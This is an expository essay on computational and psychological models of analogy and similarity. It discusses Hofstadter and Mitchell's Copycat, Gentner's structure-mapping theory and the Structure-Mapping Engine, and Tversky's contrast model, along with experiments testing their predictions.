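The temperature at the end of a run also gives a rough score for the answer, with lower temperatures for answers based on more coherent structures. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter defend Copycat's use of randomness by comparing it to a gambler's choice between two slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. The gambler does best to keep trying both, while shifting at an exponential rate towards the one that seems better. This comparison supports the design but doesn't prove it optimal, because the slot machine's arms exist in advance,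 whereas Copycat constructs its options during the run.

### From *xyz* to *wyz*

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? Many people answer *xya*, treating the alphabet as a circle. Copycat's alphabet ends at *z*, which rules that answer out. Mitchell and Hofstadter's paper, from 1989, follows one run from start to finish:

1. Codelets begin to bond neighbouring letters. The change from *c* to *d* activates *successor*, which makes further successor bonds more likely. A bridge connects *c* with *z*, because both are rightmost. The temperature falls from 100 to 76, and then to 71.
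2. The program groups *abc* as a series of successors running from left to right, and then does the same with *xyz*. It fills in a template to get the rule "Replace rightmost letter by successor of rightmost letter". Every correspondence is now an identity (leftmost with leftmost, successor with successor), and the temperature is close to zero.
3. The rule fails, because *z* has no successor. The temperature jumps back to 100, which makes it easier for existing structures to break. The letter *z*, as the cause of the failure, becomes highly active in the Slipnet and activates *alphabetic-last*, which in turn activates *alphabetic-first*.
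4. After several unsuccessful attempts to restructure the puzzle, the program builds a bridge between *a* and *z*. Earlier in the run, *alphabetic-first* and *alphabetic-last* were neither relevant nor close enough to support one.
5. Now that *a* corresponds to *z*, codelets start to read *xyz* from right to left, as *z*, *y*, *x*, in which each letter is the predecessor of the one before. The temperature falls to 60 and continues downwards as the new structures support one another.
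6. The mapping is complete, and the program uses its slippages to translate the rule.

| Concept used for *abc* | Concept that replaces it for *xyz* | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| alphabetic-first | alphabetic-last | *a* corresponds to *z* |
| leftmost | rightmost | *a* corresponds to *z* |
| rightmost | leftmost | *c* corresponds to *x* |
| rightward | leftward | the two groups run in opposite directions |
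| successor group | predecessor group | *abc* corresponds to *xyz* read backwards |
| successor | predecessor | the bonds inside the two groups |

Two of these slippages change the wording of the rule. *Rightmost* becomes *leftmost*, and *successor* becomes *predecessor*. The new rule is "Replace leftmost letter by predecessor of leftmost letter", which turns *x* into *w* and gives *wyz*. Either slippage alone gives a less satisfying answer. Changing only *rightmost* to *leftmost* produces *yyz*, and changing only *successor* to *predecessor* produces *xyy*.

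### How often Copycat gives each answer

Chance affects every step, so answers vary from run to run. The 1989 version rarely produced *wyz*. On most runs it never built the bridge between *a* and *z*, or soon destroyed it. More often it answered *xyd* (replace the rightmost letter with *d*), *xyz* (replace every *c* with *d*, which changes nothing here) or *yyz*.

According to Burns and Holyoak's *Competing Models of Analogy* (1994), *wyz* had risen to second place among the program's answers, behind *xyd*, by the time of Mitchell's 1993 book on the program. When *xya* is not allowed, people give *wyz* most often. The program can therefore reach the answer people prefer, but it gives *xyd* more often.

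Copycat has done better on two other puzzles, in which *abc* again changes to *abd* and the string to change is *kji* or *mrrjjj*. Over 1,000 runs on *kji*, its most common answers were *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*. Burns and Schreiner gave both puzzles to 140 students, of whom 66 started with *kji* and 74 with *mrrjjj*. On each student's first puzzle, the most common answers were the same as Copycat's, and a chi-squared test showed no significant difference between the students' and Copycat's answer frequencies for either string.

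That agreement is weaker than it sounds. Burns and Schreiner left out every answer that Copycat cannot produce, and students gave many such answers, though none of them often. With so few students, the test could also have missed a moderate difference between them and the program. Mitchell's earlier comparison had even fewer people (10 for *kji* and 32 for *mrrjjj*) but found clearly different frequencies. The comparison with students also assumes that differences between people resemble one person's variation over time, because the program answers the same puzzle a thousand times while each student answers it once.

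Burns and Schreiner also tested the idea behind the program, that building a representation is a large part of making an analogy. People can find much more structure in *kji*, a run of letters in reverse order, than in *mrrjjj*, so Burns and Schreiner expected people to carry a simple idea from *mrrjjj* to *kji* more easily than an elaborate representation from *kji* to *mrrjjj*. Of the 34 students who began with *mrrjjj* and answered *mrrkkk*, 23 went on to answer *kjj* for *kji*, which applies the same simple rule. Of the 14 who began with *kji* and answered *kjj*, only two went on to answer *mrrkkk* for *mrrjjj*.

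In a second experiment they changed the opening example to *aabbcc* becoming *aabbcd*. This makes *kji* the harder string to fit into a structure, and the asymmetry reversed, as they had predicted. The reversal is the more persuasive result because it counts against explanations based on the two strings themselves. It supports Hofstadter's general approach more than it supports Copycat, which cannot carry anything over from one puzzle to the next.

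### Between distance and projection

The Slipnet makes Copycat a kind of distance model with weighted distances. In terms of the weighted distance formula, W depends on the situation and can change several times during a single comparison.

An invented example shows how close this comes to projection. Each concept has one coordinate for its family (spatial direction or alphabetic order) and another for its pole, which is +1 for *right* and *successor* and −1 for *left* and *predecessor*. If the pole coordinate has weight w, the distance between two opposites in the same family is 2√w. Lowering w from 1 to 0.04 shortens the distances between *left* and *right* and between *predecessor* and *successor* from 2 to 0.4, and leaves the two families as far apart as before. Activating *opposite* in the Slipnet has much the same effect. The bridge between *aa* and *kk* also resembles projection, since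 it depends on the doubling and not on which letters are doubled.

A complete projection, with w = 0, would make the *xyz* puzzle impossible to solve, because *left* and *right* would become a single point and no rule could specify which end of the string to change. Copycat brings the two concepts close together but keeps them distinct, then replaces one with the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell regard this as essential. In their account, a concept has a core, its node in the Slipnet, surrounded by a halo of other concepts it might slip to. A slippage is a discrete jump from one core to another. Changing the weights in a distance formula makes such a jump more or less likely, but doesn't make the jump itself.

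Copycat also differs from projection in when its features become available. A projection model that chose its directions at the start of the *xyz* run would probably have kept *rightmost* and *successor*, which lead to a dead end. *Alphabetic-last* became important only because the first attempt failed. Copycat also suggests an answer to the circularity objection, because its selection of features can start without the finished comparison and a bad selection can be reversed. The earliest codelets check local facts that require no analogy, such as whether two neighbouring letters are next to each other in the alphabet. Their results activate concepts, which then affect which codelets run next.

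A projection model could use this procedure by recomputing its weights after each partial comparison, but it would still need a way to replace one concept with another. Copycat also partly resembles models that align relations, because its bridges pair the parts of two strings by their roles.

### Three objections

Hofstadter and Mitchell say they made Copycat's world small on purpose, to bring out general issues that real-world detail would hide. This is their reply to the common objection that the world is too small to tell us much about thought. *Successor* stands in for any relation other than sameness, such as "parent of" or "employed by", and a group such as *abc* stands in for a family or a workplace. They also left out facts peculiar to letters, such as their sounds and shapes, and the fact that people recite the alphabet more easily forwards than backwards.

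This is a good defence of studying slippage in letter strings, but it doesn't show that the mechanism would work elsewhere. Copycat has only about 60 concepts, so its codelets have a fair chance of reaching the relevant one. Someone who hears a moneylender called a shark has tens of thousands to choose from. The parallel terraced scan is supposed to make a search on that scale manageable, but letter strings involve too few concepts to test whether it does. Even with letter strings, the program is less flexible than people. Some students changed *mrrjjj* to *mrrkkkk*, moving to the next letter and the next number at once. Copycat cannot do this because it allows each element only one interpretation.

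A second objection is that the designers supplied the concepts by hand, together with their links and depths. Hofstadter and Mitchell acknowledge that they gave some concepts high depth because these had turned out to matter in many situations. The program therefore begins with much of what its designers had learned about good analogies. In its defence, it uses the same Slipnet for every puzzle, and the designers did not specify that *a* should correspond to *z* in this one.

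Burns and Holyoak's results help separate the contribution of Copycat's concepts from that of its search. They gave the concepts to ACME, a program that represents the possible mappings between two descriptions as a network and lets the network settle on a consistent set. ACME produced *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji* for *kji*, and both *wyz* and *xyd* for *xyz*. It also produced *kjl*, which people occasionally give but nobody had reported from Copycat.

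So codelets and temperature are not necessary for these answers, and much of Copycat's success may come from its stock of concepts. But Burns and Holyoak had to intervene to get most of the answers from ACME. Without help, it changed *xyz* to *zyw*. It gave *wyz* only after they favoured a mapping between the start of one string and the end of the other, and *xyd* only after they removed its information about successors and predecessors. Copycat's main remaining advantage is that it makes such changes itself.

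The hand-made concepts also limit what the program can show about Hofstadter's thesis. If a concept is a bundle of analogies that a person has built up over a lifetime, a model should form its concepts by making analogies. Copycat's concepts change during a run but reset before the next. Marshall's program Metacat adds a memory of earlier answers and a record of its own processing, so it can compare answers, but remembering answers falls far short of acquiring a concept like *shadow*. Language models, which researchers have since tested on letter strings, learn from text and so avoid the hand-made concepts, but they are much harder to inspect.

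The third objection is that the thesis "all cognition is analogy" may be too broad to test. Hofstadter concedes in the 2001 essay that the view may be overly ambitious and even somewhat wrong, but replies that good ideas often begin by claiming too much. The essay offers slips of the tongue as some evidence for the thesis. A speaker who has both "easygoing" and "happy-go-lucky" in mind may say "easy-go-lucky", which Hofstadter takes as a sign that several concepts were competing to label the situation. Such blends are good evidence that phrases compete, but they don't show that the competing phrases arose by analogy, since simple association between words and situations could produce the same slips.

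Narrower claims are easier to test, as Burns and Schreiner's experiments on transfer show. The broad thesis depends on counting every inexact match between a new thing and an old category as an analogy. This definition is so wide that it is hard to imagine an act of recognition that would count against the thesis. The thesis also would not help in choosing between the distance and projection models, because both produce inexact matches.

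## Computer models: structure-mapping and its dispute with Hofstadter

Structure-mapping theory makes a narrower claim than Hofstadter's thesis and conflicts with both the distance and projection accounts. In Gentner's 1983 account, an analogy is a claim that the relations among things in one domain, the base, also hold among things in another, the target. Two things correspond because they play the same role in those relations, whether or not they resemble each other. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Whether both are cylindrical has no effect on how good the analogy is.

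### Relations between relations

Besides attributes and relations, the theory has higher-order relations, which connect whole statements. For instance, CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)] means that x's collision with y causes y to strike z. A relation's arguments are the items inside its brackets.

Three constraints determine which mappings are acceptable and which of those people prefer:

- One-to-one mapping: each item in the base corresponds to at most one item in the target, and vice versa.
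- Parallel connectivity: if two statements correspond, their arguments must correspond too, position by position.
- Systematicity: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system, held together by higher-order relations such as *cause*, over isolated ones.

Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate the first two with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fido in the first sentence corresponds to Fluffy in the second, and Fluffy in the first to Squeaky in the second. Matching by raw distance would wrongly pair Fluffy with Fluffy, because they are identical.

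Systematicity explains why some relations carry over and others don't. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but in the analogy with the atom only the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron. Gentner traces this to the physics:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_p m_s}{R^2}=m_p a_p=m_s a_s$$

Here F is the force of attraction, G the gravitational constant, R the distance between the planet and the sun, and m and a the mass and acceleration of the planet (p) and the sun (s). The same force acts on both bodies, so the lighter one accelerates more and does most of the revolving. In the atom, electric charges replace the masses in the first expression for the force, but the other two expressions stay the same. None of the expressions includes temperature. People don't need to know the equations, only to sense that force, mass and motion depend on one another.

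The theory also separates analogy from other kinds of comparison:

| Kind of comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another solar system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

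Raw distance is a reasonable model of literal similarity, where everything matches. It works less well for analogy, because a measure of overall overlap could easily rank the sunflower above the atom.

Gentner requires matching relations to be identical, not just similar. If they only had to be similar, the theory would need an account of that similarity, then an account of the similarity of its components, and so on. Requiring identity answers one version of the circularity objection, but only if the two descriptions already use the same relations.

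In an early test of structure-mapping theory, people wrote interpretations of comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb", and judges who did not know the theory classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained mostly relations, but the same people's descriptions of single objects did not. People also gave higher aptness ratings to the analogies for which they had written more relational information. That fits the theory, but it is only a correlation, so the relations may not be what made the analogies apt.

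### The atom and the solar system, step by step

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, describe a program that carries out the mapping. These are the main statements it received for the atom analogy, put into words:

| Solar system (base) | Atom (target) |
|---|---|
| The sun's mass is greater than the planet's | The nucleus's mass is greater than the electron's |
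| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's temperature is greater than the planet's | |
| The mass difference and the attraction together cause the revolving | |

The program works in four stages:

1. It finds local matches. It pairs statements that have the same relation, and then the items in corresponding positions. At this point matches may contradict one another. The atom's "greater than" matches both the mass statement and the temperature statement, because the program lets one quantity stand in for another. The sun's mass also matches the electron's mass, simply because both are masses.
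2. It builds consistent groups. The program removes matches whose arguments fail to match, then merges the rest into the largest groups that respect one-to-one mapping and parallel connectivity. Here it ends up with three.
3. It draws candidate inferences. These are statements in the base that connect to a group but have no counterpart in the target. The atom's description gives no reason for the revolving, so the program substitutes *nucleus* for *sun* and *electron* for *planet*, and proposes that the mass difference and the attraction cause it. This is a guess that something else has to check.
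4. It scores each group by adding up the support for its matches.

| Interpretation | Score |
|---|---|
| Sun with nucleus, planet with electron, mass difference with mass difference | 6.03 |
| The same pairs of objects, but temperature difference with mass difference | 4.04 |
| The sun's mass with the electron's, the planet's mass with the nucleus's | 1.87 |

Systematicity enters through the scoring. Each match has some support of its own and passes 80% of its total down to the matches between its arguments. Two sources of support, a and b, combine as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). In another of the paper's examples, which compares heat flow with water flow, a match between two "greater than" statements has a support of 0.65 and so passes down 0.52. The match between pressure and temperature has 0.4 of its own, which gives

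$$1-(1-0.4)(1-0.52)=0.712$$

Matches low in a deep structure gain points from all the matches above them, so a connected system scores higher than the same number of unconnected facts.

Falkenhainer and colleagues also tested the effect of requiring matched relations to be identical. With the ordinary rules for literal similarity, the heat-flow comparison produced 14 local matches and three interpretations. When they let any relation match any other, it produced 74 local matches and 26 interpretations. Four interpretations tied for first place, and two of those matched the diameters of the water containers with the temperatures. The program therefore relied heavily on the relations' labels to limit the matches, and in this example people had chosen those labels.

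### Who fills which role

The third interpretation of the atom analogy pairs the sun's mass with the electron's. The masses match individually, but every relation between the two bodies is reversed. A list of one-place features can't represent that kind of error. "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than A" differ only in which thing fills which role. If a model represents each sentence by adding the vectors for A, B and *bigger*, the two sums are identical, so the distance between them is zero and stays zero after any projection.

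Roles can also be treated as features, as long as each relation occurs only once. The sun and the nucleus both have the features "is the heavier one", "attracts the other" and "has the other revolving around it", so projecting onto those three features pairs them correctly. But if Ann hits Bob and Carl hits Dan, then Ann and Carl both have the feature "hits someone", and Bob and Dan both have "gets hit". These features would be the same if Ann hit Dan and Carl hit Bob, even though the events would be different. Adding the feature "hits Bob" would separate the two cases, but "hits Bob" has nothing in common with "hits Dan" unless the model can split each feature into a relation and the person who fills the role.

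Vectors can make that split. One way is to multiply every number in a thing's vector by every number in a role's vector, which gives a grid of products known as a tensor product and written ⊗. With a and b for the two things, l for the role of the larger and s for the role of the smaller, the two sentences become

$$a\otimes l+b\otimes s \qquad\text{and}\qquad b\otimes l+a\otimes s$$

The difference between them is (a − b) ⊗ (l − s), which is zero only if the two things or the two roles have the same vector. If l and s are perpendicular and have length 1, multiplying the first grid by l recovers a, the larger thing. A role can therefore be a direction, and finding who fills it is an operation much like projection. (Two separate hittings need a further vector for each event, or Ann's victim and Carl's get mixed up again.)

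The objection thus rules out plain feature lists, but it does not rule out vectors. It still leaves raw distance in difficulty. With perpendicular roles of length 1, the inner product of the grid for "the sun is larger than the planet" and the grid for "the nucleus is larger than the electron" comes to

$$\text{sun}\cdot\text{nucleus}+\text{planet}\cdot\text{electron}$$

The comparison again depends on whether the sun resembles the nucleus, which the analogy ignores. A model has to disregard what fills the roles and, if there are many relations, work out which event goes with which. Matching the events is alignment, whatever format the representations have. According to Gentner and Forbus, researchers have built versions of the Structure-Mapping Engine with distributed representations, which spread each item over many numbers.

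### From shape to holding water

When asked how a cloud is like a sponge, young children tend to mention shape, while adults say that both hold water. Gentner interprets this as a shift from attributes to relations. The example is weaker evidence against projection, because a model could treat "holds water" as a single feature that adults select and young children don't.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, describe experiments in which four-year-olds had to use relations to match a pattern such as black-grey-black with either big-little-big or big-big-little. At first they did no better than chance. They improved after intensive practice with patterns in a single dimension, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Simulations with the Structure-Mapping Engine reproduced the shift from matching objects to matching relations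 by changing the knowledge given to the engine but not its mapping process.

So children may align relations all along but know fewer of them. Gentner's 2025 encyclopedia entry reports that even infants can do some analogical abstraction. It also mentions another explanation for the shift, that young children are less able to ignore a striking object. Neither explanation requires children to begin with a distance measure and later replace it.

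Gentner and Forbus describe an experiment on the order of processing in adults. People saw metaphors such as "some salesmen are bulldozers" or their reversals ("some bulldozers are salesmen"). When they had to respond within 500 milliseconds, they rated the two directions as equally comprehensible, though they already rejected scrambled metaphors. By 1,600 milliseconds they strongly preferred the usual direction. Structure-mapping theory predicts this, because alignment treats the two sides equally and the inferences come later and run one way. But a symmetrical distance would also treat the two directions alike, so the early result doesn't distinguish between alignment and distance. It is a problem mainly for models that begin by taking a property from *bulldozers* and applying it to *salesmen*, as the projection model does if the second noun selects the feature.

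### Retrieval follows the surface

People must recall an old situation before they can align a new one with it. The evidence suggests that recall depends on different similarities than alignment does.

In one set of experiments, people read many stories, then in a later session read new ones and tried to recall the originals. In one original, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk named Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. Some new stories had the same plot but different characters, such as one in which a small country sells computers to a neighbour whose missiles have missed, and the neighbour promises not to attack again. Others had similar characters but a different plot, such as one in which a sportsman kills an eagle with a bolt that carries her own feathers. People recalled the original more often when the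 characters were similar, but judged the stories with the same plot to be the sounder matches.

Falkenhainer and colleagues ran the program on five such sets of stories with two sets of rules. With the rules for analogy, the story about the country scored 22.4 as a match for the Karla story, and the story about the eagle scored 16.8. With rules that match only attributes and simple relations, the eagle story scored 7.7 and the country story 6.4. Over the five sets, scores from the first rules agreed well with people's judgements of soundness, and scores from the second agreed well with which stories people recalled. Falkenhainer and colleagues point out that the second result is not a simulation of memory, because the program only measured surface overlap and never had to search for a story.

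Critics including Hofstadter and Sander objected that memorising stories in a laboratory tells us little about how people are reminded of things in everyday life. People do produce many more analogies when asked to persuade someone, although they may invent some of these rather than remember them. A 2015 study by Trench and Minervino, which Gentner cites as having settled the point, used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants had to make a persuasive analogy about a new scenario that had the same relations as the film. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when it did not.

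Thirty per cent is well above zero, so Hofstadter's memory of the Danish pier while he struggled with an anagram is unusual but not mysterious. Experts also retrieve purely relational matches more often than novices do. But the pattern is clear enough to suggest that distance and alignment belong to different stages. Gentner and Forbus's group built a program called MAC/FAC ("many are called but few are chosen") on this idea. The first stage turns each stored description into a vector that counts how often each attribute and relation occurs, and compares these vectors with the vector for the new situation. This is fast enough to run over a large memory, but it can't distinguish "Fido chased Fluffy" from "Fluffy chased Fido", because they have the same counts. The few descriptions that pass then go to the Structure-Mapping Engine, which can tell the two apart.

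A raw distance may therefore be a good model of what people recall but a poor model of how they use it. However, the retrieval experiments don't show that the first stage weights every feature equally, so memory could instead use a projection that favours surface features.

### The 1992 critique

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, argued that programs like the Structure-Mapping Engine leave out the hard part of analogy, which is deciding how to represent the situations. Someone has already decided that the solar system consists of a sun and a planet, that their masses matter, and that "attracts" describes both the solar system and the atom, so little of the scientist's achievement remains for the program to reproduce. Chalmers and colleagues expected hand-coded, rigid representations to prove a dead end. They also rejected the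 defence that a separate module could build the representations and pass them on. They argued that perception can't be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle", because each depends on the other.

Forbus and colleagues replied that two processes can depend on each other and still be separate. Breathing and circulation are an example, and physiologists learn a great deal by studying each alone. A program can build part of a representation, map it, and use the result to decide what to build next.

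Their main evidence was Phineas, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that learns physical theories. In one run it received a description of a hot brick cooling in cold water, with no theory of heat to explain it. It found a stored case in which liquid flowed through a pipe until two pressures were equal, and used the Structure-Mapping Engine to match pressure with temperature. It then carried over the explanation, creating a new process of heat flow. Nothing in the description corresponded to the pipe, so Phineas used its general knowledge, in which immersion counts as contact, to fill the gap. It then simulated the new theory to check whether it reproduced the cooling.

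This is a good answer to the claim that building representations and mapping them are inseparable, but a weaker one to the complaint about hand-coding. People wrote Phineas's 64 general rules and 174 relational predicates, and the program started from a qualitative description of the brick rather than from seeing one. Forbus and colleagues conceded that Phineas's method of retrieving old cases was its least psychologically plausible part.

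Forbus and colleagues also turned the complaint against Copycat, whose designers had set its links by hand too. They illustrated the problem with a puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, should *Mercury, Venus, Earth* change to *Mercury, Venus, Mars* or to *Mercury, Venus, Jupiter*? The Structure-Mapping Engine could choose Mars by aligning order in the alphabet with distance from the sun. Copycat would need someone to have linked those two orderings beforehand. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, noted a similar potential criticism, that the designer writes the codelets in advance.

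The puzzle favors one side less than it seems to, because the program can align the two orderings only if both are written in the right form. Forbus and colleagues acknowledge that it can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee" if *louder* and *bigger* are two separate relations. It can match "Fred's loudness is greater than Gina's" with "Bruno's size is greater than Peewee's", but whoever writes the statements this way has already done part of the analogy. Forbus and colleagues propose to solve this with re-representation, in which the program breaks non-matching relations into parts until it finds a common one. They described this as a research goal, with only some techniques in place.

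### Later work on both sides

Structure-mapping has since become much less dependent on hand-coding. Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades the engine has worked mostly on representations computed by other programs. One of these, CogSketch, computes from drawings which shapes are above, inside or touching which others. Using these descriptions, the engine scored at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual pattern-completion test that psychologists often use to measure reasoning ability. This is strong evidence that separate modules can cooperate on a task without anyone encoding each problem by hand, though designers still chose the kinds of relation that CogSketch can detect. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) argue that one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold in tasks ranging from visual perception to debate, even though the speed of comparison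 varies. *Structure Mapping in Analogy and Similarity* (Gentner and Markman, 1997) had already extended the same process to ordinary similarity.

Hofstadter's critique has also held up well, and not only in Burns and Schreiner's experiments with letter strings. Keith Holyoak, who helped develop ACME, one of the programs Hofstadter had criticised for relying on hand-coded knowledge, came to share his concern. In *From Semantic Vectors to Analogical Mapping*, Holyoak, Ichien and Lu (2022) warn that a model's apparent successes may depend on unrealistic inputs, and that coding knowledge by hand takes a prohibitive amount of labour. They propose starting with vectors learned from text and deriving the mapping from them. The vectors supply the knowledge that was coded by hand for Gentner's early programs, but a separate process still has to determine what corresponds to what.

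## Experiments on how people judge similarity

Any fixed distance is symmetric, obeys the triangle inequality and does not change with context. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) reported experiments, mostly with Israeli students, in which people's similarity judgments broke these rules. Two of his most famous findings are among those that have held up least well.

### The contrast model

Tversky replaced points in a space with sets of features. Let A be the set of features that object a has, and B the set that b has. The shared features are A ∩ B, the features that only a has are A − B, and those that only b has are B − A. The similarity of a to b is

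$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A)$$

Here f measures the salience of a set of features, and the weights θ, α and β are never negative. Tversky called this the contrast model. Shared features raise similarity and distinctive features lower it, by amounts that can change with the task. The model includes one kind of distance as a special case: if θ is 0 and α and β are both 1, only the distinctive features count, and adding up their salience gives a distance.

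In general, though, the order of a and b matters. Swapping them exchanges the last two terms, so

$$S(a,b)-S(b,a)=(\alpha-\beta)\,[\,f(B-A)-f(A-B)\,]$$

In "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent. Tversky assumed that people attend more to the subject, which makes α larger than β. As a result, a is more similar to b than b is to a whenever b has the more salient distinctive features, as when an obscure thing is compared to a prominent one. For example, a real train has many features that a toy train lacks, and the toy has few of its own. With invented values of 6 for the shared features, 1 for the toy's own and 5 for the real train's own, and with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of the toy to the real train is 6 − 0.8 − 1 = 4.2. The similarity of the real train to the toy is 6 − 4 − 0.2 = 1.8.

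Tversky tested whether features predict similarity ratings, using 12 vehicles that included a bus, an elevator and a sled. He had 48 students rate the similarity of all 66 pairs and another 40 list each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated .68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and −.36 with the number of distinctive ones. Both counts together gave a correlation of .72, which rose to .87 when Tversky also took account of how many students had listed each feature.

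These predictions are good, given that one group of people produced the features and another gave the ratings. Tversky also reports a correlation of .94, but he estimated the feature weights for that one from the ratings. He did not fit a spatial model to the same ratings, so the study doesn't show that features predict similarity better than distance does.

### How asymmetric are the judgements?

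Tversky's main evidence for asymmetry came from 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other. He asked 69 students to choose between two wordings of each comparison, and for every pair, most preferred the one that compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only three preferred the reverse. This is a very large effect, but it concerns which sentence sounds natural, and people could prefer one wording while thinking the two countries equally similar in both directions.

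In the direct test, reported in Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*, two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country was the referent, t(20) = 2.92, a result that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. The difference was small, averaging 0.42 points. The similarity of North Korea to China averaged about 14.2 and that of China to North Korea 13.1, but a few pairs, such as Japan and the Philippines, showed the opposite pattern.

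Tversky also wanted evidence that did not depend on ratings. Psychologists already knew that people can mistake one letter for another more often than the reverse, and usually attributed this to response bias, a tendency to give some answers more often than others regardless of what they see. To avoid this bias in naming letters, he and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people two block letters in quick succession and asked only whether they were identical. One letter in each block of trials served as a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" on 17.1% of trials when the standard contained the other letter, as E contains F, and on 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard.

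Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, expected to find the rating asymmetry easily but didn't. They had 84 students rate the similarity of pairs of countries and pairs of animals on a 9-point scale. When countries and animals were presented separately, the animal pairs averaged 4.88 in both directions, and the country pairs averaged 5.48 in one direction and 5.39 in the other. The five country pairs taken from Tversky's list showed no asymmetry either. Specifying the respect, as in "How similar is North Korea to China with respect to size?", didn't produce one. A second experiment found asymmetries in some other measures but not in the ratings. Ratings were asymmetric only in a final experiment, in which each participant made comparisons in both directions.

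These failures don't refute Tversky's result. A difference of 0.42 on a 20-point scale corresponds to less than 0.2 on a 9-point scale, and the first experiment had only about 21 people in each of its four groups, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. But an effect this hard to detect can't make distance much worse as an approximation. Tversky and Gati themselves described their effects as "relatively small", and compared using a spatial map of similarities to a surveyor's use of plane geometry on a round earth. Such a map may be very useful even though it is a poor theory of how people judge similarity.

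### How geometric models can explain the violations

Two psychologists, Carol Krumhansl and Robert Nosofsky, showed how to keep distance and add something to it. Krumhansl proposed in 1978 that two objects seem less similar when they have many close neighbours. One can write this as

$$d'(a,b)=d(a,b)+u\,\delta(a)+v\,\delta(b)$$

where d is an ordinary distance, δ measures how crowded the space is around each object, and u and v are weights. If u and v differ, d′ is asymmetric even though d is not. Nosofsky's explanation of asymmetry keeps a symmetric similarity and adds a bias for each item, so that some items attract more responses whatever one compares them with. Tversky's letter experiment rules out a bias towards naming particular letters, but a bias could also belong to the letters as things seen.

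The contrast model has almost the same form. If the salience of a set is just the sum of the saliences of its features, then f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B), and the model becomes

$$S(a,b)=(\theta+\alpha+\beta)\,f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A)-\beta f(B)$$

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the others depends on one object alone. We therefore can't tell from such asymmetries whether people compare features or measure a distance and add a bias. To choose between these explanations, we would need a separate measure of salience, crowding or bias.

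Tversky adapted an example from William James that seems to violate the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because it is nearby, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Tversky granted that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality, because a rating scale has no fixed zero and adding a large enough constant to every distance always makes the inequality hold. Crowding does not help explain the example taken at face value, because Cuba's crowding lengthens the route from Jamaica to Russia through Cuba, and a violation requires that route to be shorter than the direct one.

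Attention weights explain how people can judge Jamaica similar to Cuba, and Cuba similar to Russia, without judging Jamaica similar to Russia. In Nosofsky's models of classification, attention stretches the space along some dimensions and shrinks it along others. This is the weighted distance from the shark example, with attention in place of salience. If people attend to location when comparing Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when comparing Cuba with Russia, both distances are short. Jamaica and Russia are still far apart because they differ in both location and politics.

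Attention weights act as a soft projection, since a small weight nearly removes a dimension. A geometric model whose weights change from one comparison to the next is therefore a projection model, and so is a contrast model in which the salience of features changes. This makes the dispute between geometric and feature models less important than it first appears, and both need an account of what changes the weights.

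### Context and the weights of features

In the simplest case, people select features because someone tells them what to attend to. Medin and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Lawrence Barsalou in which people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the experimenter gave pets as the context than when the experimenter gave no explicit context. This result fits the projection model well and raises no problem of circularity, because the word "pets" can make the relevant properties salient before anyone compares the animals.

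The question can also change the weights. Tversky asked one group of students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over the less well-known pair, Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another group which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the two Germanys. A single distance for each pair can't explain both majorities, since the Germanys would have to be both closer together and further apart than Ceylon and Nepal. Tversky argued that people know more shared and more distinctive features of the two Germanys, and give the shared ones more weight when judging similarity than when judging difference.

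Tversky's best-known experiments on context concern what he called diagnosticity, or how useful a feature is for sorting the things being compared into groups. He asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only the third country.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

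When people grouped Austria, Sweden, Hungary and Poland into pairs, they put the two communist countries, Poland and Hungary, together and Austria with Sweden. When Norway replaced Poland, they put the two Scandinavian countries, Norway and Sweden, together and Austria with Hungary. Tversky concluded that the grouping makes some features more salient, which changes how similar the countries seem. He found the same pattern with drawings of faces. Asked which of three faces was most similar to a neutral one, 44% of people chose a frowning face when the other two were smiling, but only 12% chose it when one of the other two was also frowning.

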